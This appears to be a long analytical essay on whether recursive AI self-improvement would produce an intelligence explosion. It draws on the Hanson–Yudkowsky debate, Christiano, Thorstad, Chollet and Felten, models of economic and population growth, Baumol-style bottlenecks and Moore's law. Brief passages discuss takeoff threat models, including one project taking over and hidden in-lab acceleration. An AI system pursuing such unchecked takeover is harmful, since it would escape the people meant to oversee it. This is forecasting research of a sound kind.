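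Hanson's scenario might also fail the test. To illustrate a new growth mode, Hanson imagines one that raises the growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in 2040 and by 6 percent of that value in 2041, so its effect grows at least fifteenfold in one year. If the effect kept multiplying at this pace, an economy that had been growing at 5 percent would grow at about 10 percent in 2042 and roughly double during 2043, before it had completed a four-year doubling. A takeoff can therefore involve the whole economy and still give very little warning.

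Even a gradual takeoff may leave little time to react. Tom Davidson later modelled one in detail. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

### Thresholds and hidden leads

Fermi's reactor is a counterexample to Christiano's argument. Yudkowsky thinks minds have a threshold like the reactor's. If he is right, an AI just below the threshold could be almost useless for improving AI, even if it were nearly as good as one above it by any ordinary measure.

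Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre kind won't cause runaway improvement by itself, but it will make human researchers somewhat faster. He accepts that nuclear weapons were a real jump, but says there were special reasons for it. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Nobody has shown whether intelligence has a gap of this kind.

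The case that recursive self-improvement would be faster economic growth is strongest while people and AI systems can share the work. It is weaker if the last few tasks that only people can do hold up everything else, because automating those tasks could produce a large gain at once.

Another worry is that AI progress could accelerate without anyone outside the company seeing it. A company could use its best system for its own research and sell an older one, or nothing. Even without secrecy, a company might hold back a system because fitting it into hospitals and factories takes time. If a month of research came to save more than a month of that work, the company would do better to wait for the next system. Customers would then see AI improve in a sudden leap, even though progress in the laboratory had been smooth.

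Christiano replies that companies can release a worse or more expensive product sooner, and will want to because it would earn a great deal. He also counts a continuous acceleration within one large firm as slow takeoff. This preserves his argument but weakens the test of it, because weaker AI could speed up research inside the firm, as he says, without noticeably raising world output.

Whether a company would sell or hoard depends partly on what it thinks its rivals are doing. Hanson warned in 2008 that a group which sees a technology as total war will refuse to share it, and that others may then have to do the same, so he wanted people to be careful about describing AI as a race that one side wins outright. Yudkowsky thought careful language would not help much, because a single AI discovery could let one project take over, however much it had shared until then.

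### What each would expect to see first

On Yudkowsky's view, economic growth would be little warning of a takeoff. AI may be useful and profitable, but growth stays ordinary until one project's system begins to improve over weeks or hours. The warning sign would be a leading project that makes most of its own progress and whose rivals can no longer catch up by copying it.

Hanson would look for a small part of the economy growing at the new rate while the total still grows at the old one. Many firms would be involved, buying from and copying each other, and the leading firm would stay only slightly ahead even as growth became very fast. A booming AI industry is not enough to show this shift, because Hanson notes that many activities grow much faster than the economy, and nearly all of them slow down once the economy's size limits them.

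Christiano expects AI to speed up research modestly at first and then greatly, with world economic growth passing 10 percent and then 20 percent a year before it reaches 100 percent. Growth of 10 percent a year would be strong evidence against the idea that takeoff comes without economic warning. Growth of 3 percent would be much weaker evidence, because all three of them expect it before takeoff.

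## The case that the feedback dies down

People who expect the feedback to die down disagree about how it will happen. Some think AI research will never speed up much, because each discovery makes the next one harder. Others think it will speed up for a while, then level off long before machines far surpass people. Still others could accept that software might improve explosively, but doubt that hospitals, farms and factories would change nearly as fast. A year of accelerating progress inside AI companies would count heavily against the first view, but it wouldn't surprise people who hold the second.

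### Whether a burst can last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad expects growth to level off. He accepts that AI may come close to human intelligence and that its progress may accelerate at some point, but he denies that anyone has given good reason to think the acceleration would last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers imagines such a machine, as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

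Thorstad compares this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 projected that population would grow hyperbolically and reach infinity in 2026. He cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with a single comparison: Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person, and he produced a computer where the average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He argues that an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability and needs much stronger evidence than one such example.

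This argument seems right about minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of mice. It is weaker against the kind of explosion Chan and colleagues describe, which could end long before machines got that far. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this position, that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but a short burst that matters for safety is credible.

### Harder ideas and slow parts

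Thorstad's first reason for expecting growth to slow is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher, so machines would face it too. He concludes that even a mild decline in research productivity, compounded over many rounds of self-improvement, would slow growth a great deal.

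But the research workforce also compounds. Suppose each doubling of AI efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and researchers never duplicate each other's work. The eleventh doubling then takes about 58 times as much research as the first. But by then the same computers can run 1,024 times as many AI researchers, so it takes about 6 percent as long. If the factor is 2.5 instead of 1.5, the eleventh doubling takes about 9,500 times as much research as the first and about nine times as long. The dividing line is a factor of two, where r equals 1 and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

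The drug figures show that research gets harder, which few people dispute. They can't show that it gets harder faster than a workforce that enlarges itself would grow, because discovering a drug doesn't double the number of drug researchers. Thorstad knows that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. His remaining argument is that nobody has shown returns would stay high enough to sustain explosive growth across many orders of magnitude. That is fair, since estimates of r for AI are uncertain even for the recent past.

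Thorstad argues that bottlenecks will slow self-improvement. Suppose a project takes ten months, and AI learns to do nine months' worth of the work instantly. The project still takes one month, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold. Long and rapid self-improvement would require every major part of the process to speed up, including mining, factory building and power generation. Thorstad thinks at least one part will probably be hard to speed up.

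In his summary he says that a single bottleneck would be enough to *halt* an explosion, which is more than the arithmetic supports. The bottleneck limits the speedup, and the limit depends on how much of the total time the slow part takes. If the slow part takes one month in a hundred, the limit is a hundredfold speedup, which most people would call an explosion.

The slow part may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model of the software loop in which people still do some research tasks, but their share of the work falls as AI improves. Better technology increases effective computing power and also loosens the human constraint by reducing people's share of tasks. In the long run, the weaker of these two effects determines how strongly better technology raises research capacity. A bottleneck that AI gradually takes over therefore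 slows growth without necessarily stopping it, and is a much smaller problem than a task that AI can never take over.

Training data is one possible lasting bottleneck. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages probably wouldn't be severe enough to stop an explosion from accelerating, though they would slow it down. The need to run experiments may be harder to overcome.

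Thorstad next argues that any way of improving AI will eventually meet physical limits, and that growth will then slow. He points to the chip industry, where packing more transistors into the same area takes more energy and risks overheating the chip, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Yudkowsky answered a similar argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he founded. He says that a supernova's heat is finite but still too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone nearby. To conclude from the existence of a limit that growth will stop early, Thorstad would need to say roughly where that limit is. The difficulty of shrinking transistors doesn't show how much software could improve on existing chips.

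### What more computing power has bought

Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 to 114 billion. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

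Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had already made this argument about chess in a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess uses the Elo rating scale, on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64 percent in their games. Chess computers' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although hardware and algorithms were both improving exponentially.

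Felten asks what would happen if the speed of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of the machine's intelligence. Raising intelligence from 1,000 to a million would then only double the speed, and intelligence would grow barely faster than in a straight line. He finds this very plausible but says, "We can't know for sure." If this is even possible, Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

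Some readers objected that the straight line depends on the choice of scale. In his next post, on Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten agreed that converting Elo to an exponential scale would turn the line into an exponential curve and give exactly the same predictions about games. He prefers the ordinary scale because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and divide human players into classes 200 points wide.

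That is a good reason to use Elo for human chess players, but it has little bearing on feedback, which depends on how much a better machine speeds up the making of the next one. If "better" just means cheaper to run, as in the efficiency models, we don't need a scale of intelligence. Thorstad's and Felten's argument is stronger against Good's original picture of ever cleverer machines. Nobody knows how much more research a cleverer machine would get done, and the chess example suggests the gain could be disappointing.

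Chess skill also has an upper limit, which is perfect play. Felten reported an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, roughly 100 points above the best program of the time, and inferred that progress would level off within a few years. There is no comparable estimate of the limit for AI research.

### Exponential growth without an explosion

Felten objects more generally to the idea of a runaway. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, he says he knows of no theoretical basis for growth that reaches infinity, and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Christiano disagreed in a comment under the post, writing that human population growth rose from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 percent. Thorstad's population example also includes a period of hyperbolic growth, so faster-than-exponential growth does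 happen for a time.

In his second post, Felten treats growth of this kind as ruled out, though he had only said he saw no basis for it. He then argues that exponential growth need not bring an explosion either. A savings account that pays 1 percent grows exponentially, but takes about 70 years to double. By his reckoning, computing capacity doubled every 18 months for some fifty years, growing about ten-billion-fold, and even that didn't fundamentally change human existence.

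He is right that exponential growth can be slow or fast, so ruling out faster-than-exponential growth doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff. Something that doubles every month grows about a thousandfold in ten months.

### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, comes closest to saying that progress will never speed up. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he treats science as a test case because it also builds on its own results. He uses an estimate that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years during the twentieth century. Their computers also improved exponentially. Yet he says physics made no more progress from 1940 to 1990 than from 1890 to 1940. In his view, the extra effort only offset the growing difficulty of making new discoveries.

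Chollet illustrates this with a small simulation. A field contains a fixed number of possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks the most valuable set of remaining discoveries that can be made with a fixed amount of effort. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but these three figures don't fit one, because the third researcher would have contributed only 120 if the drop from 801 to 310 had continued at the same rate.

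Chollet then imagines an AI whose discoveries about AI shrink exponentially. Each discovery helps it make the next one sooner, but the shrinking gains add up to a fixed total. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress falls towards zero. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the same point with simpler numbers. If an AI first improves by 50 percent of its original intelligence, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before, it can keep improving forever without reaching twice its original intelligence.

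Progress stagnates in this model because it assumes that discoveries shrink this quickly. Chollet admits he had no data to show that they do, and tells readers to treat the model as something from a random blog. He later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplies data for his claim about science. He also allows that progress could be exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to make. Depending on how many there are, that early period could take AI well past human ability.

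In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet added that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. He argues that solving hard problems takes civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and accumulated science, and that civilisation has long been improving itself at a roughly steady pace. A better brain would be one more part of that system, and other parts would soon hold it back.

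In his reply to the essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and that didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. He says the cleverest people don't show us the limits of intelligence, because all human brains have nearly the same design. He repeatedly cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game.

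AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine doesn't always need the knowledge a civilisation has built up. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the rules describe the program's entire world and settle for certain who won each game. Some parts of AI research are like this, such as making a piece of code run faster, but choosing which question to study is not.

Chollet also claims that no complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant factor. Yudkowsky correctly answers that world output is a counterexample to this general claim. But he broadly agrees with Chollet that science has recently advanced linearly. He blames human bureaucracies for this, but doesn't argue for that explanation in his reply.

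Chollet's 2012 essay accepts that an AI with exponentially growing computing resources could make steady progress or better. Much therefore depends on whether the AI's discoveries can replace those extra resources by letting the same computers do more research.

In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet doesn't deny that the loop exists. He says that one can certainly speed up problem-solving, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies a similar idea to current AI development. It argues that AI models become central to building the next models, but that developers lose more of the benefit to friction and repetition as they add agents and computing power.

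Salvaggio suggests that the repetition occurs because AI agents that work together are often copies of one trained model, so they lack the variety of a group of people. In the growth equation, this would mean a low λ, the exponent for duplicated effort.

Salvaggio also describes an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. The experiment covered only two cases, and it is better evidence about the models of mid-2026 than about their successors.

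### Fast software in a slow world

Felten separately doubts that better software would change the world quickly. He notes that people value things like health, not computing power for its own sake. Each doubling of computing power has improved health only a little, so health has grown more like his savings account than like Moore's law.

His later post on Freedom to Tinker gives a simple model of one task, such as recognising faces, in which the AI's error rate falls exponentially. The AI adds nothing while people still make fewer errors. Once it overtakes them, the gains come quickly, then flatten out because few errors are left to remove. Steady exponential progress in the laboratory therefore produces a one-time rise in practical benefit. Felten accepts that doing one task better may help with others. The model also leaves out price. An AI that makes slightly more errors than a person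 but costs a hundredth as much could be useful well before it becomes more accurate.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that a sector with little innovation can hold back every sector that depends on it. Yudkowsky answered Chollet that clever agents find ways round such obstacles, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* treats finding a way round as itself a slow process of deployment. It holds that better models matter only once people have worked out what they are good for, built products from them and put those products to use.

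None of this contradicts Chan and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about software, unless AI research itself depends on deployment. Technologik gives some reasons to think it does. Widespread use justifies the cost of training, produces data for improving the models and shows developers where the models fail. Software that improved much faster than customers could adopt it might therefore run short of money and information. Investors could cover the cost for a while, so a shortage of money would probably matter little if the explosion lasted months, but much more if it lasted a decade.

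## What the history of economic growth shows

Several of the arguments so far use the world economy as an example of a system that builds on its own results. Economic growth can look exponential or faster than exponential, depending on how far back one looks. Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which Jones (2026) takes as his starting point in *AI and Our Economic Future*. But Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the growth of world output has sped up a great deal over the past 10,000 years. People need a theory that covers both periods before they can say which case AI resembles.

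### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known theory of the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He starts from the fact that inventing a plough takes the same work whether ten people or ten million use it. If each person has some small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. For most of history, better technology mainly meant more food, which led to more people rather than richer ones, and the larger population then produced more inventions.

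In symbols, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population N, and the growth rate of population is proportional to the growth rate of technology. Together these give

dN/dt = cN²

where c is a constant. This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so the curve is a hyperbola.

The table below lists some of Kremer's population estimates. Each growth rate is the average from that estimate to his next one, and the last column is that rate divided by the population. If the growth rate were exactly proportional to population, the last column would be constant.

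| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year (%) | Growth per billion people (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 9.9 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
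| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.41 |

From the year 1000 to 1960, the growth rate rose about tenfold and the last column hardly changed. The table leaves out the thirteenth century, when population didn't grow, and the fourteenth, when the Black Death struck and population fell. The fit is poor in the earlier rows, where the last column varies thirtyfold. Around 4000 BC, population grew far faster than the rule predicts.

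Kremer attributes the acceleration to the growing number of inventors. He rejects the alternative explanation that each idea made the next easier to find and population growth merely followed. For that to explain the historical record, a doubling of technology would have to raise its growth rate about eightfold. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War with no such increase in its growth rate.

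He also found a sort of natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from one another. The larger regions started with more people, so they should have advanced faster, and by 1500 they had done so. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs or bone needles, and the last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. If size made no difference, the chance of the four regions that were still inhabited ranking in order of size would have been one in 24.

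Still, these are only a few regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. The equation also fits the Americas poorly. When Kremer sets it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, the density it gives for the Americas is about a sixth of his own estimate.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois had fitted the same kind of curve a generation earlier. Theirs is the 1960 population model that Thorstad uses as a warning. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that they lay close to

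N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Each time the years remaining halve, the population roughly doubles. The years run out in late 2026, give or take five and a half, and they named the day as Friday, 13 November, presumably as a joke. They added that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

That Friday is almost here, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. But the curve took a surprisingly long time to fail. It gives 5.0 billion for 1990, compared with Kremer's figure of 5.3 billion. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in a talk abstract, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that population was still above the curve in 1994.

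The population growth rate had started falling long before. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and averaged 1.8 percent during the 1980s, while the formula implies a rise from 2.1 to 2.7 percent over that decade. Anyone who compared only population totals would have thought the formula was still accurate a quarter of a century after the process behind it had changed. For 2020, the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

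Kremer attributes the slowdown in population growth to a limit on how fast people can multiply, not to hunger. Once technology improved faster than population could keep up, incomes rose. Above a certain income, people tend to have fewer children, partly because education and higher wages mean that parents give up more income to spend time raising them. A larger population still produced more ideas, but those ideas no longer increased the population proportionally.

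In Jones's research equation, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows exponentially at the rate λn/β. Kremer works out values that would fit both the long acceleration and steady modern growth. In the notation used here, they are λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so 1 percent growth in population gives 2 percent growth in technology. The numbers are rough, but they show that one equation can produce both kinds of growth, depending on whether better technology increases the number of inventors.

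*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that, if ideas get harder to find, this theory implies steady growth in a period like the one since 1880, when more output no longer leads to more people. The steady growth since 1880 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if something restored that link.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Kremer and von Foerster's group used population data. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, uses world output instead because he thinks it better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. His series runs from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

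Roodman's model lets growth speed up as output rises, and adds random shocks to represent accidents, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward. In one of his first twenty simulations starting from 10,000 BC, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. When he started the model from 2019 instead, output reached infinity by 2047 in half of the simulations, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes was one in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is right, which is in doubt. Roodman himself doesn't believe output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that something the equation leaves out will start to matter.

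The fitted growth rate rises roughly with the 0.55th power of output, so the growth exponent is 1.55 and each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The next doubling would therefore take 13 years, and doubling times would approach zero around 2060. This is later than Roodman's median date because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the equation implies. The equation also underestimates some earlier growth. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the paths he simulated from earlier data, and the next two data points were also surprisingly high. To Roodman, this strongly suggests that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

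In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the available data, including recent archaeological series. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an earlier book.

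Whether growth appears to accelerate depends on the population estimate for AD 1. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by about 0.061 percent a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in AD 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the two rates were about 0.042 and 0.034 percent, and growth slowed.

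The other long series do not provide much of an independent check either. Hanson's growth modes depend on the same stretch of history, and the world output figures he used rest on much the same ancient population estimates as Kremer's.

In a reply under Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the data between AD 1 and 1500 are mostly unreliable, but he did not think this favoured the view that growth rose in a few separate jumps. He argued that discarding the data just leaves everyone less certain. He also said that a series of three exponentials should fit better than a smooth curve because it has more parameters, but it fits the good data after 1500 terribly. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy, when any rise that follows a power of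 output is enough to send the curve to infinity.

Garfinkel seems right that nobody can tell a smooth trend from a few jumps in the data before about 1500. The evidence for a smooth trend is therefore too weak to extrapolate a date for takeoff. A history of a few jumps doesn't rule out another, as Hanson's forecast shows, and Roodman is open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes. But if the Industrial Revolution was a single event with its own causes, the past gives less reason to expect a second one, and the case for takeoff has to rest on what AI would do.

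### Workers that an economy can build

Davidson stresses that labour, capital and technology could all accumulate over the past 10,000 years. After the demographic transition, labour no longer grew with output, because richer societies didn't have more children. AI might change this. If computers could do people's jobs, societies could use extra output to build more computers, which would add both workers and inventors. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate.

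Standard growth models do not explode, which Roodman attributes to their assumption that labour and technology grow at fixed rates that nothing in the economy can change. In Robert Solow's model, savings add only to factories and equipment. In Roodman's example without that restriction, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each stock grows from 2 to 6, and output from 4 to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have doubled each generation, from 1 to 2 to 4, which is ordinary exponential growth.

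Ideas never get harder to find in this example, which is generous. But even if they do, growth can accelerate when machines can do every job, including building machines. Say each machine produces half its own value in a year, and people reinvest a fifth of the output. The stock of machines then grows by 10 percent a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 20 percent a year. Harder ideas delay that improvement, but whenever technology does improve, the growth rate goes up. (The example ignores wear and tear, and the land, energy and minerals that machines need.)

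Those omissions could matter a great deal. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity uses up, his simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed. Most of the argument also depends on "every job" meaning literally every job.

### Weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) treats AI as the latest stage of automation, after textile looms, steam engines and computers. In its model, production is a collection of tasks, and machines take over more of them over time. The paper derives conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI back to this work.

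The history of economic growth also provides the most important argument that growth might not take off. The economist William Baumol noticed that when some activities become much more productive and others don't, the stagnant ones take up a growing share of the economy. Growth may then depend less on what we are good at than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

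For example, suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces only restaurant meals. Each meal needs one unit of cooking and one unit of serving, and at first a worker can do one unit of either in a day. So 50 people cook, 50 serve, and they produce 50 meals a day. Now suppose that each year kitchen machines double the amount a cook can do in a day, while the amount a server can do rises by 1 percent, and workers move to wherever they are needed.

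| Year | Units per cook | Workers who serve | Meals per day | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50 | n/a |
| 1 | 2 | 66% | 67 | 34% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 91 | 12% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 102 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 110 | 1% |

Suppose an economy only cooks and serves meals, and cooking becomes a thousand times more productive while the number of meals not much more than doubles. Nearly everyone now serves food, so the economy grows only as fast as serving improves. Someone living through the first year might well mistake the initial burst of growth for the start of an explosion.

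Either of two changes would remove the limit. If machines learned to serve in year ten, and serving then also doubled every year, the number of meals would double every year too. If diners were happy to fetch their own food, nobody would need waiters. Economists would say that cooking can then substitute for serving. The main question is how far such substitution is possible in the real economy.

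William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching takeoff in growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily, productivity growth should speed up and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital, so he tested for these and other signs. He found that capital's share was rising but productivity growth was not accelerating, and concluded that a singularity was not near. His data end long before today's AI, so they are not evidence about its effects. The tests are still good because they could support or contradict the idea of an approaching singularity, and they mostly use statistics that governments already publish.

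Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu were more favourable to the idea of rapid growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They think growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be very confident about it.

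In his recent work, Jones puts more weight on the tasks that remain, which he calls weak links because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones considers it distinctly possible that AI will speed up economic growth, but only once it has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. He and Christopher Tonetti also find, drawing on the record of past automation, that growth accelerates, but slowly.

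He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner even while they limit the benefits. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for growth, but someone could use it to break into the financial system.

Baumol's argument also implies less about AI itself than people sometimes suppose. Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that total growth can be slow even while large parts of the economy are radically transformed and living standards rise substantially. The restaurant economy grew by 1 percent in year ten, and an outsider could not have inferred from that figure what had happened in the kitchen.

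### What carries over to AI software

A self-improvement loop that runs entirely inside AI research would not be held back by slow progress in restaurants or hospitals, or even by the time it takes to build new chip factories. The history of economic growth is therefore only limited evidence about how fast such a loop would run.

The history of economic growth shows that a self-improving system can grow faster than exponentially for a long time. The data from 1500 to 1960 are good enough to support this, even if estimates for ancient times are unreliable. The record also shows that such growth can end well before any resource runs out, because one part of the feedback loop stops responding to growth in the rest.

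But it doesn't follow that AI software would accelerate, because growth could accelerate more easily in the old loop. If land accounts for a third of production in Kremer's model, which is his own generous estimate, each doubling of technology supports eight times as many people. Doubling the efficiency of AI software on a fixed stock of computers gives only twice as many AI researchers. So growth in the farming world accelerated as long as the returns to research, λ/β, were above one third, whereas progress in software alone accelerates only if they are above 1. If λ is 1 and β is 2, for instance, population growth keeps speeding up while progress in AI software slows down.

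Kremer's values of λ and β give a ratio of 2, which would be more than enough for takeoff. But this is weak evidence about AI, because the ratio describes technology in general, rests partly on the ancient data that Garfinkel criticises, and requires inventors to help each other more than they duplicate each other's work.

The economy-wide loop, in which machines build machines, can accelerate even when the ratio is below 1, but each turn involves construction and manufacturing. Someone who thinks returns to AI research are low could therefore expect no explosion in software but still expect the economy to grow explosively once robots can build factories. The two loops are also connected. Cunningham and colleagues note that higher output can pay for more computers and data, which might relieve shortages that hold back the software loop.

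Research has weak links too, such as choosing which question to study. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills that make AI research more efficient without improving much at the broad range of work the economy pays for. They say that Jones's essay and a 2025 review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek largely set this distinction aside. If AI does improve this unevenly, slow economic growth would be poor evidence against a software explosion, and fast progress in AI laboratories would do little to show that an economic explosion was coming.

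The economic figures to watch are Nordhaus's and the share of spending that goes to tasks only people can do. If that share keeps rising as AI improves, the economy is behaving like the restaurant.

For AI software, the question is whether progress would speed up if the number of researchers and computers stayed constant. Both have been growing quickly, so faster progress alone does not settle it, just as von Foerster's contemporaries could not tell from a growing population whether the feedback loop was still operating. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. Outsiders could then begin to separate what the AI contributes from what the company is paying for.

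## What Moore's law shows

Engineers design chips on computers, so each generation of chips helps to make the next. The chip industry therefore looks like a working case of self-improvement, and Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, calls Moore's law the best historical analogy for growth in machine intelligence. Yet the industry never ran away, and the doubling time stayed near two years for about four decades. (People also quote 18 months, usually for computing power.)

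### Using chips and running on them

In 2008 some readers of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky thought this record counted against Yudkowsky's argument. One of them, Tim Tyler, argued that each generation of technology already speeds up work on the next, and that this is why technology advances steadily at all. On this view, the feedback loop that Yudkowsky expected from AI had already been running for decades without an explosion.

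Yudkowsky answered in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from December 2008, with a story about a friend who discovers investing. The friend earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. The bond earns him money, but it raises his income only once, by half a percent. If he put $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvested 80 percent of the interest, his investment would grow by 4 percent a year for as long as he kept reinvesting. So the way to test a feedback loop is to give the system more of its own product and measure how much faster it then produces more.

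Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, or receiving computers from 2018 that were sealed so the engineers couldn't learn how to build them. He guessed that either change would alter the doubling time by only a month or so, because he assumed Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on its engineers' computers. But if the engineers were software running on the chips, chips from six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. He didn't think this scenario realistic, but used it to illustrate how much more a sustained feedback loop changes a growth curve than a single gain does.

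Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" to mean both growth that accelerates and a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow. Many such loops never accelerate. He also thought the model left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

A former Intel engineer who posted as Jed had a more practical objection. He had spent two years in Intel's process engineering area, where he ran the AI lab. He explained that better computers allow better simulations of the slowest paths through a circuit, which lets designers cut their safety margins. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster. Yudkowsky replied that he'd had no idea Intel depended so heavily on physics simulations.

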